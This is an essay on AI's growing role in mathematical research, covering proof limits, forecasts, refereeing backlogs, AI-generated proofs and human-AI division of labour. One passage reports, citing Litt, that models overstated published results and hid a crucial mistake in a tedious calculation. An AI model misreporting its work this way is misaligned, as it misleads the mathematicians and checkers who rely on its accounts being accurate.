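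Undecidability also means that some short statements have only extremely long proofs. If a program could calculate from a statement's length how long its shortest proof could be, it could determine whether the statement had a proof by checking every string up to that length. Church and Turing showed that no program can determine this for every statement.

The other result concerns proofs of limited length. A program can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols by trying every string up to that length. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 strings of 1,000 symbols. Faster methods exist for many statements, and the theoretical question is whether any single method is fast for all of them.

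This question about proofs is *NP-complete* if *n* is written in the input as a row of *n* marks. (If *n* were written in ordinary digits, the proof could be astronomically longer than the input.) NP-completeness means that a computer can check a proposed proof quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It also means that a fast method for answering this question would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

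3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for many variables satisfies every condition on a list. If such a choice exists, there is a short proof of this, which gives the choice and checks each condition. A fast way to detect short proofs would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

NP-completeness applies to the yes-or-no question of whether a short proof exists, but finding the proof is not much harder. One can ask whether a short proof begins with a given symbol, then whether one begins with a given pair of symbols, and so on until the proof is complete.

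Nobody knows whether a fast method exists. This is the P versus NP problem, and most researchers expect that none exists. October's new algorithm for 3-SAT isn't fast in this sense. In 1956, Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that if a machine could find proofs of length *n* in about *n* or *n*² steps, it could replace the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions.

If P and NP are different, no algorithm can quickly find a short proof of every statement that has one. No mathematician could do it either, unless the human brain can do something that a computer can't efficiently simulate.

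Neither result predicts when practical progress will stop, because both are about all possible statements. Mathematicians study a tiny, unusual selection of these, mostly ones that resemble statements they already understand. The same limits applied in 2022, when provers still failed on many school-level problems, and in November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI has even extended the theory behind these limits, with OpenAI's October result on solving polynomial equations in fractions.

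### How past forecasts turned out

In 2000 Timothy Gowers predicted a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics, followed within a century by computers good enough at proving theorems to transform research completely. In 2023 Terence Tao predicted that AI could be a reliable coauthor in mathematics by 2026. The Decoder reports both predictions and counts Tao's as accurate.

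Tao was right about the models' ability, but "reliable" is generous. Early in 2026 Litt told Scientific American that models would overstate published results when citing them, or hide a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. A model is a reliable coauthor only if a person or Lean checks its work.

Litt's own forecast was much too slow. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, about whether AI could write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by March 2030. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI had to do new research without detailed guidance, for at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would be the judge. He stood to lose $750 or win $250, so the bet was worth taking only if he put the chance of AI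 succeeding below 25%.

By February 2026, Litt expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded at the start of August, after OpenAI announced its ten results, although he told Be Giant that no AI paper had yet met the standard. He had also written that an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis should settle the question, but a human guided the November proof. October's zero-free strip for the zeta function is a better candidate, if the model really produced it from a single prompt.

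Forecasts of benchmark scores were accurate in 2025 but far too low in 2026. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In May 2026, the bets in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a 4% chance that any model would reach 90% by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% in September. The errors in the benchmark's old version partly explain the low odds, because they had made such a score almost unreachable.

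Forecasts about the Millennium problems missed by more. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one of the problems by 2030. The median estimate in both groups was about 20%, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, gave 40%.

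Their caution came partly from the wording, which counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. That requires publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't meet those conditions before late 2028, so the forecast is formally still open, though AI produced the proof in 2026.

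In November 2025, a small group of users on the forecasting site Metaculus expected someone to solve the Riemann hypothesis around December 2059. Their estimate moved to the 2040s by July 2026 and to about 2035 just before the proof appeared. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05% chance that an effort of this kind would succeed within 40 days.

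Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the closest forecast. In early 2025 he said that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. His timing was nearly right, but it was OpenAI that announced a solution to one version of that problem, in September 2026, about 20 months after his forecast. One good guess isn't enough to show that executives are reliable forecasters, particularly when they are also raising money or recruiting.

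Journalists' descriptions of the state of automated proving went out of date within months. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. That was a fair reading of the August result, but it gave no hint of what would happen by November.

Most of the mistaken forecasts were too cautious, though people are more likely to remember forecasts that progress dramatically outpaced. Litt also recalls that when he made his bet, people were exaggerating what the models could already do. Many of those claims have since come true. The record is a reason to expect faster progress than a cautious expert predicts, but not to believe every claim about what AI can do today.

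### Current forecasts

Etingof and Gerovitch expected in October that the trend would continue and that AI would soon uncover a large amount of highly interesting mathematics, though they didn't know how far it would go. In August, Litt thought that AI could do some kinds of *Annals*-level work but not others, and that it might be able to write any *Annals* paper the following year. He based this forecast on how quickly the models had overcome obstacles he had expected to last.

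A forecast about AI working alone gives a much later date. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI will independently settle a Millennium problem and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026 the median answer, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035. That forecast predates the autumn's results and includes the time a journal would take, so it is a poor guide to when AI will find such a proof.

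The boldest current forecasts concern P versus NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls it the "Final Boss" of the mathematics people have cared about in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), but he doesn't give a date. The night before Alpöge's announcement, a dinner companion suggested that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, and Aaronson replied that nobody could be sure of such things any more.

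Bettors have been less cautious. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the market's probability of a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week of the Riemann proof. He calls this an overreaction, though he thinks the 5% was too low. He also thinks the market's 16% chance of a verified solution by the end of 2026, then 37 days away, is too high, and that its odds for 2029 and later are too low.

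There is a mathematical reason to doubt the earliest dates. Theorems from 1975 and 2008, the second by Aaronson and Avi Wigderson, show that two broad families of proof methods cannot settle P versus NP. Many of AI's successes so far have come from combining known methods in unexpected ways, and mathematicians already know that many of those methods will fail on this problem.

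## Can checking and understanding keep pace with AI proofs?

As proofs become easier to produce, the growth of mathematics depends more on people who check them, connect them to earlier results and explain them. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao warned that the field could go from a shortage of proofs to results arriving faster than people can process them, The Decoder reports.

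Computers can probably check formal proofs as fast as AI produces them. The rest of the work of checking and understanding proofs still takes mostly human time, and mathematicians get little credit for spending it on someone else's proof.

### A simple model of the backlog

In a hypothetical field, journals receive 100 papers a month, each paper takes 20 hours to referee, and specialists can spare 2,000 hours a month, so they just keep up. In any field, if *A* papers arrive each month, each takes *h* hours to referee, and specialists can spare *H* hours a month, the backlog grows by *A* − *H*/*h* papers a month whenever that number is positive.

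Arrivals could plausibly double to 200 papers a month, since arXiv's monthly count of mathematics papers more than doubled in the year to September 2026. If referees still handled 100 a month, 1,200 papers would be waiting after a year, and a new one would wait another year for its turn.

Formal checking helps with part of the referee's work. Suppose 12 of the 20 hours go to checking the proof and the other eight to judging whether the result is new, interesting and clearly written. If the paper comes with a Lean proof, the referee saves the 12 hours but spends one hour confirming that the formal statement matches the one in the paper, so the total falls to nine hours.

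| Case | Average hours per paper | Papers arriving per month | Papers handled per month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Arrivals double, no Lean proofs | 20 | 200 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Arrivals double, 42% have Lean proofs | 15.4 | 200 | 130 | 840 |
| Arrivals double, all have Lean proofs | 9 | 200 | 200 (could handle 222) | 0 |
| Arrivals double again, all have Lean proofs | 9 | 400 | 222 | about 2,130 |

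Forty-two percent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Even if every paper had one, the field could absorb only one doubling, not two.

In practice, the backlog would be harder to see, because editors would reject more papers unread and many preprints would find no readers. Before AI, editors often struggled to find a single referee even for great work, according to *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026). More papers used to usually mean more mathematicians, who could share the refereeing, but an AI system that writes a paper doesn't add a referee.

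One hour may also be too little for comparing statements with the original problems. The website Left to Solve lists 45,232 open problems and invites people to point their AI agents at them. On 1 December the press reported 2,616 as solved. Number 10's *SP-03* (2026) says that thousands of the machine-accepted submissions still need adjudication and that many have turned out to address the wrong question. Number 10 is a blog critical of mass-produced proofs, but Lean can't catch the fault it describes. At an hour each, comparing 2,616 statements with their originals would take the model field more than a month of doing nothing else.

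In September, Tao (2026) wrote that promising problems are now the scarce resource. AI companies don't publish their failures, so nobody knows which problems are still safe to start on. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a large AI effort to solve it first. He fears that mathematicians will respond by keeping good research directions to themselves. Readers can be short of time as well, and secrecy would make that shortage worse because fewer colleagues would know enough about a project to read the result.

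### What accumulates, and who pays

Programmers call it *technical debt* when they write code quickly and badly, which saves time now but creates more work later. Research had a similar problem before language models. *Research Debt*, a 2017 essay, applied the idea to fields such as mathematics, where every newcomer has to work harder than necessary if there are no good tutorials, reviews and textbooks.

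In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, argues that AI is quickly adding to mathematics' technical debt. He starts from the claim that a solution is valuable mainly for the insight it gives. The discoverer has to put that insight into a form others can use, and the community then has to work through it, which can take enormous effort. Current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. Their proofs may be correct and contain new ideas, but they are often cryptic and full of needless calculation. Human work goes through a similar stage, but authors try to move past it.

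Cohn gives two examples from human mathematics. Maryna Viazovska solved a problem that he had attempted for years, and he counts this as a gain for everyone, including himself, because her solution opened lines of work he could contribute to. Shinichi Mochizuki published a purported proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers, but the wider mathematical community has not been able to understand it. Cohn writes that even if the proof is correct, it has not had the impact one would hope for.

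Cohn also describes lists of open problems as invitations. A mathematician who accepts one gives back to the community in return, by helping others understand the solution and by posing new problems. A company that takes a problem from such a list and posts a raw proof hasn't given back in either way.

Specialists in the area are left to check AI proofs and write them up. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, criticised the company's offer to let Tristan Buckmaster write the article about its proof. The poster argued that turning more than 100 pages of model output into a proper paper is "a monumental and thankless effort" and should be a job for OpenAI's own staff. *AI Debt* (2026) describes the same pattern in other professions, where people save time by using AI while judges, teachers and reviewers spend time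 checking the output.

In *Community and Company*, the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts explains why the work is thankless. She writes that proving a theorem brings a duty to explain it, including which steps are new and which are well known. Her own most visible paper improved some bounds on running time, mostly with ideas already in the literature, and readers value it because it is pleasant to read. But she says it would have been hard to justify the time spent on the writing without the better bounds. If an AI system proves a theorem first and explains it badly, an expert who could explain it well no longer has the usual justification of a new result. Cohn expects the rules about credit to change, perhaps quickly.

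### The case for refusing AI

Max Weinreich wants mathematicians to stop using AI altogether. He wrote the first draft of his essay in the last week of July, prompted by an experiment with Danus, the multi-agent system that keeps a graph of proved facts. Ronnie Cheng had finished but not yet released a paper on matroids. He gave the project to Danus, which solved the problem and wrote up an equivalent proof without access to his paper.

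Weinreich argues that a paper normally shows that its author has practised mathematics and completely understood something, since people understand best what they have written up themselves, but that a paper written by such a system does not show this. Tao has suggested giving people who verify and digest a proof some of the prestige of proving it first. Weinreich thinks that checking thousands of AI papers sounds boring, and that companies will offer to automate it too.

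The argument about writing is plausible, but it doesn't quite support refusal, because a mathematician who rewrites a machine's proof from scratch would presumably learn from it in much the same way. It is a better argument against posting the machine's version without rewriting it.

His most original proposal is for people to *co-own* mathematical ideas. Anyone could claim co-ownership, even years after publication, by showing that they understand a paper as well as we expect its author to. Journals would decide what evidence of understanding to accept. He also wants institutions to fund AI-free work and departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI. About 150 mathematicians wrote to him in the six weeks after he circulated the essay. This led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by late September.

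Weinreich admits that co-ownership would take immense amounts of time, since explaining one paper in full can fill a graduate course, but he says people who no longer write papers will have that time. In the model field, if each of the original 100 papers a month took 500 hours to produce, mathematicians spent 50,000 hours a month on them, 25 times the 2,000 hours the field spends on refereeing. Moving a tenth of that time to reading would raise refereeing time to 7,000 hours, enough for 350 papers a month without Lean. The field has enough hours, but few people have a reason to spend them reading, and co-ownership is meant to give them one.

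### Repairing the October papers

The most visible repair effort is for OpenAI's October manuscripts. On 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) announced in *oai-math-revised* a public repository for improving them. They say the write-ups are sometimes hard to understand and incomplete in their citations. They invite anyone from students to professors to help, and are looking for reviewers in each branch of mathematics.

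The only available count is of the 17 manuscripts withdrawn or repaired by 10 October. The repository's announcement, made at the start of the work, has no figures for missing citations or finished rewrites. Rewriting all 372 families of results in the release is a large job. At 40 hours each, which is only a guess, it would take almost 15,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about eight people.

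The rewriters also lack information that a human author would have. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the results come with a summary of the model's attempts. For the others, anyone who wants to explain why an approach was worth trying has to work out the reason from the finished proof.

OpenAI set up procedures for revisions and citations, consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians before the release, and promised better citations and exposition. The Simons Foundation has begun a $15 million programme on AI in mathematics, and Torres notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are paying for part of it. Tao remained critical in late November, saying on a podcast that the companies are "sitting on this pile of toxic waste" and do minimal cleanup (Faisal, 2026, *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*).

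Another approach is to leave most of the proofs rough. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* describes Tao's idea of automatically generated libraries of rough proofs, some of which people would refine. He compares making AI write publishable papers to refitting cars for streets built for pedestrians. If one in ten of the October results deserved a full rewrite, the rewriting would take 1,500 hours instead of 15,000, but someone would first have to identify those results.

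Formal proofs need repair too. The company Math Inc. generated a 200,000-line Lean proof of Viazovska's results while the Mathlib community was partway through a multiyear project to formalize them. The proof verified the theorems, but it had no intelligible structure for other people to build on, so Mathlib could reuse little of it.

### AI as referee and expositor

One reply is that AI can also do the reading. It has become good at finding mistakes. In a small test described in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Alonso Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. It flagged mistakes in five papers, and he confirmed all five. One was in his own 2023 paper, in a calculation he had wondered about for some time. The test doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed.

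MathArena, a project that evaluates AI on mathematics, ran a larger test. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, summarises it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of arXiv papers and looked for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and graded by severity.

| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
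|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Edge: the intent is clear, but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |

The 1.5% is only two papers, so the rate is uncertain, but at the old rate there would have been about eight. Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also suggests that a model may have more trouble spotting errors in AI-generated arguments, so the newer papers may only look better. Missed errors can't easily explain the whole drop. Just over a quarter of papers in that period disclosed AI use, and if the model had missed every major error in a quarter of the papers, the rate would have fallen only to about 4.5%. Undisclosed AI use could account for more of the drop. Planting known errors in human and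 AI proofs and comparing how many the model catches would help settle the matter.

The test looks for false theorems. A true theorem with a broken proof has no counterexample and would pass, so the study doesn't measure how well AI checks proofs.

Using several AI referees helps less than one might hope because their errors are not independent, as Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité explains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but their agreement doesn't establish that the argument is correct. Suppose three referees each miss 40% of errors. All three would miss only about 6% if their mistakes were independent, but still 40% if they had the same blind spots.

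There is less evidence about how well AI explains mathematics. AI can shorten a proof, as the compact Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis proof showed, but shorter proofs aren't always clearer. Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample is more encouraging. Weinreich is alarmed that it reports AI-generated thoughts that Tao obtained while writing the post. He compares this to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and so is only a messenger. The comparison is apt for deciding who deserves credit, but someone who understands the counterexample better after reading the post has learned something, whether the thoughts came from Tao or from AI.

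In the model, if AI assistance cut the referee's time from nine hours to five, the field could handle 400 papers a month, enough for the second doubling. Each further doubling would require halving the human time again, and eventually the referee would hardly be reading the paper.

### Does a proof that nobody understands add to mathematics?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have argued since 1979 that a theorem earns belief when people read it, criticise it, take it apart, generalise it and absorb it into their own work. They say this process depends on human attention, which is limited. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they apply this argument to the October release, which they call industrial pollution. They write that posting a result is different from submitting it to the community that vets and digests mathematics.

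This argument is weaker than it was in 1979 as a claim about certainty, because several independent programs can now check the same formal proof, but it is stronger as a claim about usefulness. Learning only that a statement is true often confirms what experts already expected. They hoped the proof would give them a method, or a concept that made other questions easier. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis recalls a theorem of his own whose proof was straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the framework in which it became easy to express.

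An unread proof could even do harm. Once it solves an open problem, no one else can get credit for solving it first, so fewer people have a reason to look for a proof that would teach them something. Some mathematicians won't read the AI's proof either. The set theorist Asaf Karagila writes in his *Blog posts from 2026* (2026) that he has not read a Lean proof by ChatGPT in his field and doesn't intend to.

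The best opposing argument starts with results that matter whatever their proofs look like. Anyone whose theorems assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis or the Riemann hypothesis needs to know whether it is true, even if they never read the proof. People can run an algorithm without knowing why it works. András Juhász of Oxford argues, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), that the goal is to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. He wants to preserve the human ability to explore mathematics, but he sees no merit in keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

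People can also read a proof later if nobody reads it at first, and AI proofs do contain ideas that people recognise. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from another branch of mathematics. Two days after the October release, he reported in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the trick appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. Someone who knows the trick can start to learn from them even if they are badly written.

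Both sides can be right about different results. Refuting a widely used assumption is valuable immediately, while a proof of something that everyone believed and nobody uses is worth little until someone learns from it. Most of the 372 October results are probably closer to the second kind, so their value depends on whether people read them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all of them could do many new things, some of them practical. Gowers fears that fewer people will spend years becoming experts, and that the literature will grow enormously within a decade or two with no human community that understands it.

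Aaronson mentions a third possibility, which is to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well. Proofs that no person had read could then still lead to new mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis built on an AI argument, but with Alpöge's guidance.

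## Can people and AI go on sharing the work, and for how long?

People will probably take part in mathematical research for a long time, but their share of it will probably change. Sharing the work can mean that AI's share of output stays about the same, that people and AI keep their current tasks, or that a mathematician with AI still does better than AI alone. Any one of these can end while the others continue. If AI output grew tenfold and human output stayed the same, AI's share would rise sharply even though nobody had stopped working. People could also keep choosing the problems for decades after AI had learned to choose them equally well.

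AI's share of new mathematics is rising fast, and the way people and AI divide the work has changed within a year. How long people will contribute to discovery depends mostly on whether they still improve on what AI does alone, and nobody has tested that properly.

### How fast the AI share is rising

Let A be the number of papers in which AI did some of the mathematics, and H the number in which people did all of it. The AI share is A/(A + H). The odds, A/H, are easier to project because they have no upper limit, while the share can't exceed 100%. If A and H each grow at a steady rate, the odds do too, but the share follows an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears 100%.

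The share therefore stays constant only if A and H grow at the same rate. Suppose a field starts with 100 papers of each kind a year, A doubles every year, and H grows by 7% a year, as the number of mathematics papers did before 2026. After five years, A is 3,200 and H is 140. The AI share is 96%, even though people write 40% more papers without AI than they did at the start.

The counts of substantive AI use in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* give the following odds.

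| Month (2026) | Papers with and without substantive AI use | Odds | Doubling time since the month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 73 and 5,192 | 0.014 | |
| April | 110 and 4,987 | 0.022 | 47 days |
| May | 174 and 5,351 | 0.033 | 54 days |
| June | 253 and 5,853 | 0.043 | 74 days |
| July | 470 and 5,994 | 0.078 | 35 days |
| 1–20 August | 632 and 3,855 | 0.164 | 24 days |

Over the whole period the odds rose almost twelvefold, doubling about every 42 days. At that pace, A and H would have been equal around 27 November, and the AI share would reach 90% in early April 2027.

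The projection gives a share of 23% for mid-September, while De Bie's hand count of two fields, which used a looser definition, gave 35%. The projection rises to 49% for 24 November. The closest available figure for comparison is about 29%, the rough estimate based on Quanta Magazine's report that half of new papers disclosed AI use of any kind.

Disclosed AI use of any kind allows a fairer comparison. In Abrishami's count, 4% of papers disclosed it in April and 25% in August. The odds of disclosure doubled every 41 days over that period and, if the November figure belongs to the same series, about every 63 days after that. At the earlier pace, about 65% of papers would have disclosed AI use by late November, so growth has probably slowed.

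The six-week doubling time is a weak basis for a projection, because the doubling time measured from one month to the next ranged from 24 to 74 days. Starting from August's odds, the halfway point would come in mid-October at the fastest of these rates and in late February 2027 at the slowest.

The data also can't show where the growth will stop. Some mathematicians refuse to use AI and others won't admit to it, so the disclosed share may level off well below 100%. If the ceiling is 60% and we measure the odds against it, the March and August figures give a doubling time of 40 days instead of 42. The curves with 60% and 100% ceilings are hard to tell apart in August, but by 27 November the first reaches 40% and the second 50%.

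Rules can also change the figure. De Bie reports that Springer will require AI statements with all new journal submissions by the end of the year, which will raise disclosure even if nobody's use of AI changes. arXiv's monthly limit on submissions may lower the AI share if heavy users of AI are the ones who reach it.

Nearly all the papers in A have human authors, so A mostly counts joint work, and even a share of 100% would not mean that people had stopped taking part. But AI may be replacing some coauthors, as mathematicians ask it for help they once got from colleagues. Contaldi found that the average number of authors on a mathematics paper fell from 2.33 in September 2025 to 2.09 in September 2026, and that the number of single-author papers rose by 70% within a year. However, two-thirds of the growth in papers came from an increase in the number of authors, and some of the additional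 authors may be newcomers who had no colleagues to ask.

### The division of tasks

Klowden and Tao expected mathematicians to specialise more (*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, March 2026). One mathematician might use AI assistants to prove results under a senior colleague's direction, while another might read the latest work by people and AI and propose new questions. Everyone would still need a broad knowledge of the whole process.

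For the medium term, they borrow a distinction from computer security between a blue team, which builds things, and a red team, which looks for faults. They consider AI fairly safe on the red team, where it reviews what people have written. On the blue team, they think it should produce only what the red team can verify, and that red team can include people and proof checkers.

This rule still makes sense, but it no longer reserves the creative work for people. Lean can verify a proof of almost any length, so the rule allows AI to write as many formal proofs as it can find. AI has also become a good red team, as MathArena's search for false theorems showed. Klowden and Tao wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a fully autonomous AI, but the disproof of the unit distance conjecture made that statement out of date about two months later.

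People still do more to make a result useful to others. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compares public accounts of AI's work on 11 long-standing problems with human papers on the same problems. The human papers contain much more discussion of methods, assumptions, limitations and questions for later research. The AI accounts focus on closing problems and recombining known ideas.

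The study compares what people and AI systems have written, not what they can do. An announcement of a solution has a different purpose from an ordinary paper, and a company has little reason to list the questions its model left open. An AI system might write a good section on open questions if someone asked for one.

Everyday work is also divided differently. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that the most common use its writer heard about was learning techniques from unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, said that he would once have had to read a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it applied to his problem. Here AI finds the technique and a person uses it in a proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was closer to the reverse, since Alpöge supplied the first ideas and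 Claude did most of the technical work.

### If every result needs some human time

A simple model explains why people might stay essential even if AI became extremely good at proofs. In the imaginary field from the previous section, mathematicians spend 50,000 hours a month producing 100 papers, or 500 hours per paper. Suppose 300 of those 500 hours go to finding the proof and 200 to choosing the problem, judging the result and explaining it. If each paper needs *h* human hours and people have *L* hours a month, they can't produce more than *L*/*h* papers a month, however fast the AI is.

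| What AI does | Human hours per paper | Papers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 100 |
| Cuts the proving from 300 hours to 30 | 230 | 217 |
| Does all the proving | 200 | 250 |
| Does all the proving and half of the rest | 100 | 500 |
| Leaves people one hour per paper | 1 | 50,000 |

The first 90% of the time saved on proofs adds 117 papers a month, and the last 10% adds 33. After that, a better prover adds no more papers. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time.

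This benefits mathematicians because their time becomes more valuable. A paper takes 500 hours of human work at the start and 200 once AI does the proving, so each hour produces more. Nobody is out of work, because every paper still needs some human work.

But by the same arithmetic, halving the remaining 200 hours of human work would double output, so AI companies have a reason to try. The model doesn't show whether they can succeed. The human part may shrink quickly if it is mostly writing. If it consists of people coming to understand the result, AI can help them but can't do it for them.

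The model also assumes that nobody will skip the human share of the work. OpenAI's October release shows that a company can publish hundreds of results that no person chose individually or wrote up. Human hours therefore limit how many results people have chosen, judged and understood, but not how many theorems AI can prove. They remain a bottleneck only as long as mathematicians insist on those steps before counting a result as finished.

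### If AI is better at every task

People can be useful even where AI is better at everything, as long as AI's time is scarce. The economist David Ricardo explained the principle in 1817 with an example in which Portugal needed less labour than England to make both wine and cloth. Both countries still gained when Portugal concentrated on wine and England on cloth. Each specialised in the product in which it had a *comparative advantage*, meaning the one it could make by giving up less of the other product than its trading partner would.

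Suppose that every result needs a proof and an explanation, with these working times:

| | Hours to find a proof | Hours to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 100 | 20 |
| AI system | 1 | 10 |

The AI system is 100 times as fast at proofs but only twice as fast at explanations. Suppose people have 2,000 hours a month and the AI system has 1,000. If they work separately, people complete about 17 results and the AI system about 91, or 108 in all. If people only write explanations, they can explain 100 proofs. The AI system finds those proofs in 100 hours and completes about 82 more results by itself in the other 900. Dividing the work this way raises the total to 182, even though the AI system is faster at both tasks.

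The arrangement depends on the price of computing. A mathematician has to work 20 hours to save the AI system 10 hours, so an hour of human work is worth half an hour of machine time. If machine time costs $800 an hour, it makes sense to pay a mathematician up to $400 an hour, but if it costs $60, the limit is $30. Someone who needs to earn at least $40 an hour would have to find other work once the price of machine time fell below $80 an hour.

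These prices are invented, but Epoch AI estimates that costs actually fall 13-fold each year. If machine time followed that trend, its price would fall from $800 to $80 in about 11 months. If AI also helped the mathematician write each explanation in 5 hours instead of 20, at negligible cost, an hour of human work would save two hours of machine time. The threshold would then drop from $80 to $20, which would prolong the sharing of work by only about six months.

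Comparative advantage would still exist at that point, because an hour of human work would free some machine time, but that time wouldn't be worth enough for a mathematician to live on. The price of machine time might stay high if other industries outbid mathematicians for computing power, and readers might pay extra for explanations by people. Either would let people earn a living from the work for longer than the example suggests.

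Few mathematicians earn a living by selling results, however. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, attributes academic jobs to demand for teaching. Some students major in mathematics because they enjoy it, and many more take courses that mathematicians teach for engineering, business and other departments. Avigad, who directs an American institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, thinks both kinds of demand could shrink. Students may enjoy mathematics less if it just means asking AI, and engineering departments won't need courses that ignore the tools engineers use. A university could therefore cut its mathematics department while the mathematicians there were still useful in research, or keep the department long after AI had overtaken them.

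### Chess and computer algebra

Chess is the usual example of a partnership that didn't last. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a format he called advanced chess, in which both players could consult a computer. For some years, teams of people and computers played better than either alone. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win an online tournament open to any combination of players and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had chess programs, largely because they were good at deciding which program to trust in which position.

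The human part of that advantage then shrank. In a similar tournament in 2014, human-computer teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. In 2017 the program Zor finished first, ahead of the best human-computer team. The advantage therefore lasted for most of the two decades after Deep Blue's victory. This estimate is approximate because it is based on a few tournaments with different hardware and opponents, and win totals also depend on how many teams and programs entered.

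Computer algebra is a more encouraging example. Programs such as Macsyma, from the late 1960s, and Mathematica, from 1988, can factor expressions and work out integrals far faster than people, and mathematicians still use them as tools. One explanation, from a 2014 passage quoted in Understanding AI, is that mathematicians have kept just ahead of computers "like action heroes outracing a fireball". If machines take over much of today's research, mathematicians will reclassify it as computation and move on.

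| Feature | Chess | Computer algebra | Mathematics with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The rules | The user | The conjecture, or whoever chooses the question |
| Automatic check | The result of the game | Often possible | Lean for proofs, nothing comparable for definitions |
| What the machine does alone | The whole game | One calculation | Whole proofs and draft papers |
| What people do with the result | Enjoy it, learn from it | Put it into a larger argument | Use it, build on it, try to understand it |

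Proving a given conjecture is much like chess, because the goal is fixed, a program can check whether an AI system has reached it, and the system can practise millions of times without a person. Once a system can find the whole proof, a person who suggests the next step may only get in the way. Asking AI to prove one lemma is more like using computer algebra, because the mathematician knows how the lemma fits into a larger argument.

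Reclassifying research as computation works only if people can move on to something that machines can't yet do. Computer algebra left people plenty of other work, because the programs couldn't find proofs or read papers. Language models can work on a whole problem, and they can do much more than the task that mathematicians have just given up. Daniel Litt has written that the technology is very likely "bigger than the computer", according to Quanta Magazine.

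The timing in chess doesn't carry over to mathematics either. AI went from a silver medal at a school olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis in 28 months, so a human advantage in proving could disappear much faster than it did in chess. But chess has no equivalent of building a theory, and nobody knows how long people will keep an advantage in that part of mathematics.

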